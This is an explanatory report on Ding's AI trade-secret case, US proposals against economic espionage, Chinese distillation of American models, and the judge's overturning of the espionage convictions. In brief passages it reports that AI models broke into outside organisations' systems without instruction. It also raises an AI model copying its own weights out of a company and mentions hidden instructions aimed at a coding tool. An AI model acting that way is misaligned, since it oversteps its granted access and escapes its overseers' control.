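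Besides arguing that the popular figures are too high, Cohen pointed out that most of them omit unpaid royalties, which he thought were probably huge in China's case, and technology that companies hand over under pressure. He also admitted that when he was the US patent office's representative in Beijing in the 2000s, he argued for a higher diplomatic rank by citing an estimate that officials often repeated, of $250 billion and 750,000 lost jobs.

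The available evidence supports an annual loss in the billions, and quite possibly tens of billions, but not a confident claim of hundreds of billions. Lyons can show that AMSC received too little or that small companies need help without the largest figure, but he needs a reliable estimate to show that his more expensive proposals would be worth their cost.

### How often prosecutors bring a case

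Lyons said the Justice Department brings ten to twenty cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that created both crimes in Ding's case. *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA* counts 205 prosecutions from 1996 to 2019, an average of between eight and nine a year. The annual total reached ten in only ten of those 24 years and never exceeded 16.

Other counts are similar. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) reported about 124 prosecutions in the first 16 years, and the law firm Perkins Coie counted about 69 in the eight years of the Obama administration. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, had recorded six prosecutions for theft of trade secrets partway through fiscal 2026.

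Lyons therefore somewhat overstated the number of prosecutions, and the lower figure strengthens his point that they are rare. He also used "economic espionage" for both crimes, although only 18 of the 205 prosecutions were for economic espionage under § 1831, an average of less than one a year.

The share of thefts that goes unpunished is harder to determine. Lyons spoke of thousands of incidents, but no one can count them if most victims stay silent, as he believes. Some incidents may also involve lawful recruitment or information that does not qualify as a trade secret.

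### The ten proposals

Lyons presented outlines instead of draft bills, and titled two of them the Foreign Economic Espionage Designation Act and the Malign Foreign Interests Disclosure Act. Grassley mentioned two related bills of his own. One would stop Chinese parties from using lawsuits to obtain American secrets, and the other would improve enforcement of the law that requires agents of foreign interests to register.

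Congress has changed trade-secret law after similar hearings. In 2014 Passman welcomed a plan by Senators Chris Coons and Orrin Hatch to let trade-secret owners sue in federal court, and Congress created that right in 2016.

Two of the proposals would pay people to report thefts. The first adapts the *qui tam* rule in the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the government receive part of the money it recovers. A company that reported state-sponsored theft to the Justice Department would receive a share of any fines, forfeitures and sanctions penalties. Investigators would keep the report confidential for 12 to 18 months to protect the company from retaliation. But the share might be small. A third of Sinovel's fine would have been $500,000, hardly enough to persuade a company with hundreds of millions in losses to risk its Chinese business.

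The second would offer money or immigration benefits to individual informants, such as employees of front companies or members of talent programmes. This is more relevant to Ding's case, because Google learned of his start-up from an outside source. A reward might have brought someone forward sooner. It could also encourage false accusations, and an informant living in China would take a serious risk to claim it.

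Lyons's third proposal would make companies and investors criminally liable for knowingly benefiting from trade secrets acquired through economic espionage. Both existing statutes already cover a company that possesses a secret it knows to be stolen, so the change would mainly affect investors and others who profit without holding the documents. Once the Justice Department established that an entity had benefited from state-sponsored theft, the entity would automatically lose access to American exports, imports, patents, finance and government contracts. It could regain access by paying restitution, no longer using the secret and accepting monitoring. The Commerce Department could also ban imports of any product containing stolen technology.

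Prosecutors could not easily have used such a law against MiraclePlus, Zhisuan's investor. They would have needed to show that MiraclePlus knew about the theft, but at Ding's trial they portrayed it as one of those he deceived.

Lyons also overlooks existing powers in claiming that beneficiaries "face no consequences." The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who benefit from trade-secret theft. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess reported. According to the IP Commission, Congress gave the president power in 2014 to sanction foreigners for economic espionage by hacking, but two years later there was no sign that President Obama had used it. The commission concluded that the government had much better tools than before but had left them largely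 unused. A new law alone would not ensure that the government used its powers.

The fourth proposal is modelled on counterterrorism law, which makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a group on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations. Lyons wants a similar list of foreign economic espionage organisations, which could include talent programmes, front companies and networks that pay for inside information. Anyone who knowingly took money or another material benefit from a listed organisation would commit a crime, even if prosecutors could not show that the person had stolen a secret.

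Lyons cited Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who took a $50,000 monthly salary from a Chinese university. But a jury convicted Lieber in 2021 under existing laws, for false statements and tax offences connected with his work in China. The new crime would have been little use against Ding, who applied to a Shanghai talent programme but is not known to have received money from it.

Organisations on Lyons's new list could challenge their inclusion in court, especially if the evidence against them came from intelligence sources. Lyons himself complained in his testimony that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, persuaded a US court to overturn its designation as a company with military ties because the Defense Department lacked enough unclassified evidence.

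Lyons's fifth proposal would create a public register of entities in the United States that receive material support from a country of concern, including investment, subsidies and state research agreements. The register would have no minimum ownership share, so companies could not use small stakes to avoid disclosure, but it could also fill up with ordinary businesses. The seventh proposal would require counterintelligence assessments of federal contractors and grant recipients, and would let technology companies check employees for foreign influence.

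The eighth proposal would override state laws that hinder such checks. Lyons singled out a California law that requires employers to obtain consent for certain background checks and let applicants have a copy of the report. Google is based in California, so the override would have applied there, but a check before Ding joined would not have found his contacts with the recruiter, which began more than a year later. To find them, Google would have had to repeat the check while he worked there.

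The sixth proposal would let companies use certified timestamps to show when they developed a secret, then bring a fast challenge against a patent they believed a competitor had based on it. The patent holder would have to prove independent development within a 12-month process. Moving the burden of proof would help victims who cannot see a competitor's records, but it would also make an honest inventor defend work that no one had shown to be stolen.

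The last two proposals would make security cheaper. A tax credit would cover part of the cost of monitoring for theft, and a federally backed scheme would insure companies against theft by foreign states, charging lower premiums to those with better protection. Insurers would need to estimate what each secret was worth. *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?* (Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat) found little research or agreement on how to do that. None of the ten proposals would change the accounting standard that Lyons blamed for hiding losses, or require a victim to disclose a theft.

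Cohen instead wanted Congress to rebuild the capacity it had in its former research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, so that the government could anticipate Chinese progress, whether it came from theft or research. Cohen brought the office's 1987 report to the hearing, which had warned that China could greatly narrow the technological gap within thirty years. Lyons answers this kind of argument by saying that American companies cannot compete fairly against a state that subsidises its own companies and helps them steal.

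### The China Initiative and the risk to researchers

The Justice Department had already tried a broad campaign of prosecutions with its China Initiative, begun in November 2018. In 2020 it asked US attorneys in all 94 districts to bring cases. John C. Yang, who leads the civil rights organisation Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2026 that there was no apparent basis for expecting such crimes in every district (Yang, 2026, *Testimony of John C. Yang*).

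Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese connections rather than with stealing secrets. Yang cited a 2021 *MIT Technology Review* analysis of 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. According to the department's press releases, almost 90% of the defendants were of Asian descent.

One of the academics was Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on research for NASA. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every charge. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) called the result a humiliation for the China Initiative. The judge used the same rule that Chhabria later used to acquit Ding of economic espionage. Hu's acquittal was final, however, because the jury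 had returned no guilty verdict for an appeals court to restore.

The government accused Hu of concealing a relationship, whereas a jury convicted Ding of theft. Ding's case therefore does not show that the China Initiative was right to pursue academics over disclosure forms, and Hu's acquittal does not make Ding's theft less serious.

Yang also cited research on defendants under the Economic Espionage Act. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of them from 1996 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. These figures alone do not prove discrimination, because Chinese recruiters may approach people of Chinese descent more often and the number of thefts for China may have grown. More troubling, defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to win acquittal, have all charges dropped, or receive probation after admitting only to false statements. Such a large difference would be hard to explain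 if prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone.

An investigation can do harm even without a conviction. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, sent publicly available information to a former classmate in China. She told investigators she thought she had last met the classmate in 2011, when it was 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement. They later dropped the case, but her department still tried to fire her.

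Yang warned that such cases drive away researchers the United States needs to compete with China. Scientists of Chinese origin at MIT described a "psychological fear", and new enrolment by international students fell two years in a row during the China Initiative. The fall could have had other causes, such as visa policy or tuition costs. The researchers' fear is easier to connect to the investigations, but it is harder to measure how many people left or stayed away because of it.

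Yang accepted that Chinese economic espionage is a serious problem, but told the committee, "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). He wanted investigators to have specific evidence of wrongdoing before they open a case. He also wanted agencies to report how many investigations end without charges, and researchers to be able to correct honest mistakes on disclosure forms without being prosecuted.

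Lyons had addressed this concern in April. He wrote that Congress should target the party-state and not the Chinese people, who he said were often its first victims. The state can pressure their families or stop them from leaving the country, and a researcher may join a talent programme without knowing that the government is behind it. He called the ability to attract talent, including Chinese talent, one of America's "most decisive competitive advantages".

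Some of his proposals follow that principle. The new crime of taking money from a listed organisation would depend on what a person knowingly did, not on ancestry, so a researcher who did not know of the money's connection to the organisation would not be guilty. Someone under pressure from Chinese intelligence could report it and be protected instead of prosecuted. Lyons compared this to Operation Paperclip, the American programme that recruited German scientists after the Second World War.

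Lyons believes that every Chinese citizen must help China's intelligence services on request. If that is true, an employer checking staff for foreign influence could treat citizenship or relatives in China as a warning sign. Lyons's plan to override California's law would also take away applicants' right to see the report on them. An engineer who lost a job over a mistaken date or someone else's records might never find out why.

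## Warnings about the theft of AI technology, April to December 2026

The Senate hearing on 22 April was one of four official warnings about China and American AI in nine days. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also held a hearing, on 16 April. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling the smuggling of AI chips "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement", according to *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified at the hearing. His written testimony, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), described China as a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030.

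The day after Lyons testified, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memo about the copying of American AI models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he blamed mostly China-based actors and said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection. On 24 April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

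Ding had copied documents, while Moolenaar was talking about hardware and Kratsios about questions put to AI models. Politicians often call all of this theft, but the law and the quality of the evidence differ in each case.

### Four ways to obtain a company's AI technology

| Route | What the other side gets | Main US law | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider copies files | Documents, software or a trained model | Theft of trade secrets or economic espionage | Strong in Ding's case, thin on how often it happens |
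| An outsider breaks in | The same | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, as well as the trade-secret laws | Good evidence of some breaches, but often little about who was responsible |
| Distillation | A model's answers, for use as training data | Mainly contract law | Good evidence that it happens on a large scale, weak evidence of how much it helps |
| Diverted chips | Hardware | Export controls | Nvidia's chief executive acknowledges smuggling, but the amount is uncertain |

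Ding's is only one case, but it is well documented because Google's logs recorded his uploads, the FBI searched his accounts and both sides could test the evidence at trial.

Toner gave the Senate two examples of break-ins. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026, about two weeks before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She did not attribute either breach to China.

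She had an example of theft for every kind of AI secret on her list except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which she considered most valuable. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, so they are harder to copy than Ding's PDFs, but the Mercor breach shows that thieves can move that much data. Four terabytes takes about nine hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company that watches for large transfers might stop one, whereas Ding's uploads were small enough to go unnoticed among the millions that Google recorded each day.

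Chip smuggling involves hardware rather than secrets. A buyer obtains the chips, perhaps through an intermediary in South-East Asia, and sends them to a customer that US rules bar from having them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that the company had followed the rules. Two days before the hearing, House lawmakers had questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

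### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a more capable AI model, called the teacher, to improve a less capable one, called the student. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. The student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all possible answers. Given a photograph of a cat, for example, the teacher might assign 90% to "cat", 9% to "fox" and 1% to "lorry". The student would learn from those numbers that cats look more like foxes than lorries.

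Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its text, so a rival cannot easily copy it in this way. But the text is useful as training data. Toner explained to senators that high-quality data is a major factor in how capable a model becomes, and that developers therefore look for ways to produce large amounts of it automatically. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer gets access to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.
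2. It sends prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as correcting faulty computer code.
3. It checks the answers and keeps the useful ones.
4. It trains the student on the prompts and answers, so that the student gives similar answers to similar prompts.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Researchers at the same university and Meituan, the delivery company that had once considered hiring Ding, published another paper in February 2026. They had used an OpenAI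 model to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers with limited computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics often distil commercial models for research. AI companies object when a competitor distils their models to build a rival product.

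In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security, a national security law site, described the accounts as fraudulent. They averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough that many could have looked like ordinary business customers. OpenAI told the House Select Committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

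Toner stressed that distillation cannot be used to steal an entire model. Unlike a thief who copies the weights, a company that distils a model gets only the model's answers, and still needs its own student model, engineers and computing power. The answers let it shorten or skip some stages of development.

### Why distillation is different from what Ding did

Ding took confidential Google documents that a jury found to be trade secrets. A company that distils a model, by contrast, collects answers that the model's owner sells to customers. This makes trade-secret law, which permits reverse engineering, hard to apply to distillation.

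Reuters noted in AsiaOne that distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, the company can close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but a breach alone does not carry a prison sentence.

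Toner thought that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. False accounts strengthen that argument because they involve deceit. Prompts designed to reveal a model's hidden reasoning also strengthen it, because the owner has chosen not to sell that reasoning. US Commerce Department officials also warned only that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property when they met Chinese regulators for talks in Chengdu in July 2026.

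News reports sometimes use stronger wording. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* said the US government had accused Chinese companies of distilling models "illegally". The three agencies behind the September advisory referred to violations of terms of use in the passage that Defense One quoted. CyberScoop also noted that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the material used to train their models. The legal questions are different, but both disputes involve a developer training a model on someone else's work without permission.

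### What Toner recommended

Toner advised Congress not to adopt measures aimed only at distillation. She wrote that no one knew how much distillation helped Chinese developers or how well companies could prevent it, and that the effort could take staff away from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. Stricter controls would also block some legitimate customers, because a business that sends a model thousands of coding questions may look much like a competitor collecting training data.

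She preferred measures that would help against several threats at once. The government could share more intelligence with AI companies, and the companies could share more of what they detect with the government. The Justice Department could clarify how far competition law lets AI companies work together on defence. The companies already exchange some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but she had heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit these exchanges.

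Because evidence was lacking, Toner also recommended that the FBI and the intelligence agencies find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation, whether the government helps them, and whether emails or memos set out their plans. Investigators had Ding's slides, messages and applications to work from, but a record of millions of prompts gives them much less information about who ordered the distillation and why.

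Toner also urged Congress to press AI companies to improve their cybersecurity. She cited a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the companies could improve many areas immediately but would need to invest for years in others to resist the most sophisticated attackers.

She warned against letting companies use the risk of theft as an excuse for secrecy. She argued that they can keep their training methods secret and still publish the results of safety tests or disclose how much they use AI to develop new AI. This was part of a wider concern about control. She told Senator Hawley that at present the winner of any AI race between the two countries "is the AI", according to CSET (2026), the Georgetown centre she leads.

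### The letters to nine AI companies

On 29 April Grassley and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. They asked for written answers to nine questions by 26 May, according to Banks' office in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave the deadline as 20 May.

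The senators wanted to know:

- how each company vets its staff and monitors those with privileged access, and which weaknesses it thinks AI companies share;
- whether it can protect its model weights from Chinese attackers, and what it would need if it cannot;
- how many people have access to the weights, how many of them are Chinese nationals, and which jobs it closes to Chinese nationals;
- whether it would notify the government of a suspected theft, including an attempt by one of its own AI models to copy weights out of the company;
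- what help it would like from the government.

The companies' answers do not appear to be public.

Grassley and Banks cited Ding's conviction as an example of the threat. They wrote that the Justice Department "found" that Chinese national policies had motivated him, but the department, as the prosecutor, can only allege a motive. Judge Chhabria had expressed doubt about that allegation when he let the case go to trial.

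The case is also an imperfect example of their main concern. They argued that stealing model weights is more like taking a finished product than a blueprint. By that comparison, Ding took blueprints, since none of the seven categories of trade secret in his case consisted of weights.

Ding's case offers a test of their questions. A count of Chinese nationals at Google would not have helped anyone find him, because it would also have included many colleagues who had done nothing wrong. The question about monitoring is more useful. Google had many safeguards and still missed Ding's main uploads until an outside source told it about his start-up. A company that replied only with a list of its safeguards would leave out the most important information, which is how often they catch an employee who is trying to avoid them.

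The senators' focus on nationality has a basis in the threat they described. They cited an April 2025 report, which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and that employees with family or money in China are especially easy to pressure. An employer could respond by giving such employees a safe way to report threats. It could also exclude them from sensitive jobs, but that would make them less likely to report anything. John Yang testified in June about the related danger of treating ancestry as a sign of guilt.

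Companies may do less than the senators wanted, partly because of the state employment laws that worried both Toner and Lyons. Companies also have to decide what to monitor, which is hard when an engineer can handle thousands of documents in an ordinary year. Restricting access to a model's weights is easier than restricting access to ideas, because far fewer people need to copy the weights than need to know how their colleagues are training the model.

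On 5 August, Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about two disclosures (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Without human instruction, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not realise its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Anthropic had separately reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

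Both incidents are relevant to insider security, although neither was a theft for China. An AI agent, like an employee, works with access the company has given it, so a company that monitors only its human staff could miss an agent copying files.

Banks also asked Bessent how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models. He had asked the companies much the same question in April. Even if they had answered, he evidently still thought the government needed to look into it.

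### What former officials told the House

The House Select Committee returned to the subject on 25 June with a hearing on Chinese economic espionage and influence in American states. *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists three witnesses: Yang; Michael Lucci, founder of the organisation State Armor; and David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

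Magnier reported that Shedd described a Chinese campaign combining hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. Shedd called it "instrumental" in China's economic and military rise. His description is difficult to test because it covers both legal and illegal activity. For example, a Chinese investor may gain access to technology by investing in an American company, without anyone committing a crime.

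Four weeks later, on 21 July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was not keeping up. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that a Chinese intelligence officer choosing targets today would look at the companies developing the most advanced AI models. He argued that protecting government secrets was no longer enough because private companies now hold much of what foreign spies want. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) described the testimony.

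H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the response to the threat "has lagged way behind". He blamed the focus on counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American companies. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

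Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, expected AI to change counterintelligence by helping analysts detect human spies. He also wanted stricter action against chip smuggling and criticised the Trump administration for easing chip exports.

These witnesses know how the agencies work, but Defense One's account gives no figures on how many investigators work on AI companies or how many cases they miss. Defense One's more telling point is that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research. A framework would not guarantee better results, but it could give a company a clear place to report a suspicion about an employee before it has enough evidence for the police.

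### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation. It named six Chinese companies. The allegations below come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
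| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, to improve its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate the coding tool Claude Code with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
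| Z.AI | Billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by spreading them over many accounts and sending them through cloud providers and resellers that remove customer information. When an American company blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another. These details make the allegations more credible than a general accusation, although outsiders cannot check most of the underlying records.

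They also challenged DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. If they are right, the figure understates the cost of building such a model, because American companies had already paid for part of the work.

The agencies wrote only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them. According to CyberScoop, leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but contain no instruction to distil American models.

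The agencies recommended that American developers improve their detection systems, share intelligence with one another and change the responses they give to suspected distillers, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The last recommendation is the most contentious. A company would secretly alter its model's answers to make them less useful as training data, while telling legitimate researchers what it was doing. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing. The risk is greatest for businesses that send many difficult questions, and these businesses are often an AI company's best customers.

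Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At the Chengdu talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials had also expressed openness to acting against any conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitment.

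Their defence is right about the technique, which American companies use too, but it does not address the false accounts or the breaches of contract.

### How much distillation explains China's progress

The three agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The US official who spoke to Reuters said that distillation on an industrial scale was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

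Toner had been closer to their view in April, when she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary factor. She was relying on public information, five months before the September advisory. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee took a position closer to the US official's, finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They drew partly on the advisory, so their finding is not entirely independent of it.

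The counts of accounts, exchanges and tokens measure how much the Chinese companies collected, not how much their models improved, so they cannot settle the disagreement. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish a result that favoured the American position.

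Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported in July that prominent American developers were in turn building products on Chinese open models. This differs from distilling a closed model through false accounts, because the makers of open models publish the weights for others to use. The American developers' choice also suggests that the Chinese models are worth using, however their makers trained them. The House committees treated this popularity as a danger in itself. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about Chinese models, and warned that American businesses could come to depend on the Chinese models.

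Distillation is probably a better explanation of how a developer catches up than of how it could take the lead, because the method requires a teacher model that is already better at the skill. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation also does not remove the need for advanced chips, and the US government said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to them.

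## Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions, May to September 2026

Judge Chhabria rejected a complaint about jury selection on 12 June 2026, upheld the seven theft convictions on 29 June and acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage on 20 August. The espionage convictions failed mainly because Ding finished the charged thefts in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn and winter.

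### The test for an acquittal

In February, Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which a judge can apply during or after a trial. The prosecution of Anming Hu, the Tennessee engineering professor, ended under the same rule. The judge in Hu's case heard argument on it during the trial and put off his decision, according to LexisNexis.

Chhabria had to let the verdict stand if any rational jury could have reached it by reasonable inference from the evidence, but not if the jury had to guess. Whether a conclusion is an inference or a guess depends on what other explanations the evidence leaves open. If an engineer copies a design on Monday and offers it to a rival on Tuesday, a jury can reasonably infer that she had the rival in mind when she copied it. If she makes the offer seven months later, after changing jobs and failing to raise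 money elsewhere, she may have only just thought of it, and the jury would need other evidence to be sure she had the rival in mind from the start.

The lawyers also asked for a new trial. A judge may weigh the evidence himself when deciding that request, so he can grant it even if he denies an acquittal.

### Theft first, state customers later

At the first hearing, on 12 May, Chhabria told prosecutors that they faced an "uphill battle" to defend the espionage verdict, Courthouse News reported. He was "somewhat skeptical" because he saw too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China, according to *Ex-Google Engineer's Bid To Nix Conviction Nears Partial Win* (Eslinger, 2026). He ordered both sides to submit further written arguments and set a second hearing for 16 June.

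By then the judge had grown more doubtful. According to Courthouse News, he said it was a "real stretch" to think a reasonable jury could find that Ding meant to benefit a Chinese instrumentality when he uploaded files in spring 2023. The table shows the sequence of events that troubled him.

| Period | What Ding did with the files | Evidence of plans involving the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded them from Google to his personal cloud account | None that Chhabria thought sufficient |
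| September to November 2023 | Kept them in the account | Meetings with a state-owned company and local officials; slides citing government policy |
| December 2023 | Downloaded them to his personal computer | Talent programme application; memo about selling services to state-controlled bodies |

Criminal law generally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to exist at the same time. Section 1831 follows this principle by punishing someone who takes a secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The thief must therefore have had that intent or knowledge during the offence.

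Without this requirement, a person could become guilty of a more serious crime just by changing his mind. For example, an engineer might copy a design in January for a private company, then decide in October, without touching the files again, that a foreign ministry would be a better customer. Her crime in January was theft of trade secrets, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years. If her decision in October turned that into economic espionage, the maximum would rise to 15 years. Sending the design to the ministry might be a new crime, but prosecutors would have to charge her with sending it and prove that she did.

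A person's later conduct can be evidence of his earlier intent, and juries often rely on such evidence because few thieves write down their plans. To save the espionage verdict, prosecutors argued both that Ding's conduct in the autumn revealed a plan he already had while he was uploading, and that he was still committing the crime in December, when his interest in state customers was plain.

### The claim that Ding had a plan from May 2022

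Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued in May that Ding had boasted in November 2023 of his relationships with Chinese instrumentalities. He said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could think Ding already had this in mind months earlier. Chhabria replied that it was "too great a leap" to infer from those contacts what Ding had intended the previous spring.

At the June hearing, Boome put the plan's beginning even earlier. He said the government had argued at trial that Ding, while uploading files in spring 2022, already planned to make Zhisuan successful by partnering with the Chinese government. He said a reasonable jury could find that "even as far back as May 2022" Ding had conceived the plan he later carried out.

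Chhabria did not accept this even for the end of the charged period. He said it was "very hard" to conclude that Ding had the intention in April "based on what he did in September or October". He also disputed Boome's account of the trial, because he thought prosecutors had proved the thefts of 2022 and 2023 and shown Ding's later interest in state bodies, but had never connected the two.

The claim about May 2022 is hard to believe because Zhisuan did not exist then. Ding was talking to Yuan Ye about a job at Rongshu, a data security company, and the name Zhisuan dates from March 2023. To accept Boome's argument, jurors had to believe that Ding was planning government partnerships for a company he had not yet thought of.

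Prosecutors had a better case for spring 2023, when Ding was copying documents while seeking money for an AI supercomputer. The last charged theft came about five months before the first evidence of interest in state customers. A witness had told the jury that AI was a priority for the Chinese government, and jurors might have thought that anyone planning such a business in China would expect state bodies to be among the buyers.

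But those five months have another explanation. Ding and Yuan met three well-known investment firms in April 2023, and none invested. Ding then left Rongshu, joined a start-up incubator and began looking for customers of his own. He may have turned to state bodies because he needed business, without having thought of them when he copied the documents. Prosecutors also could not rely on what any founder in China might expect, because that would come close to inferring intent from the company's location and industry, and Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that a benefit to China as a country was not enough.

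### The December download

The prosecutors' other argument concerned the files Ding downloaded from his cloud account to his personal computer in December 2023. By then he was pursuing state customers, so they would not have to infer what he had been thinking months earlier. But they had to show that the download was part of the crime.

In May, Assistant US Attorney Roland Chang called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime". He argued that both times, Ding took the documents without permission and intended to benefit someone other than Google.

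Chhabria distinguished the uploads from what Ding did in December. Each upload took new information from Google, so prosecutors could have charged every upload as a theft. In December, Ding only moved information he already had, and Chhabria said he could not see how transferring stolen files "to a different medium" could count as another theft. Downloading the files did, however, make another copy of them.

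In June, Molly Priedeman, another assistant US attorney, described the events differently. She said that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", and that they involved the same secrets, scheme and goal and formed a "continuing course of conduct".

The change of wording has legal consequences. Federal jurors must agree unanimously on every element of a crime, but not on the means by which the defendant committed it. If the uploads and the download were separate crimes, convicting Ding on the download would require all 12 jurors to agree that he committed theft in December. If they were only different means of committing one crime, jurors could convict him while disagreeing about which one they relied on. An offence that continued until December would also overlap with Ding's approaches to state bodies.

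Chhabria was not persuaded. "The crime is completed," he said of the theft in April. "How is downloading in December 2023 the same crime?"

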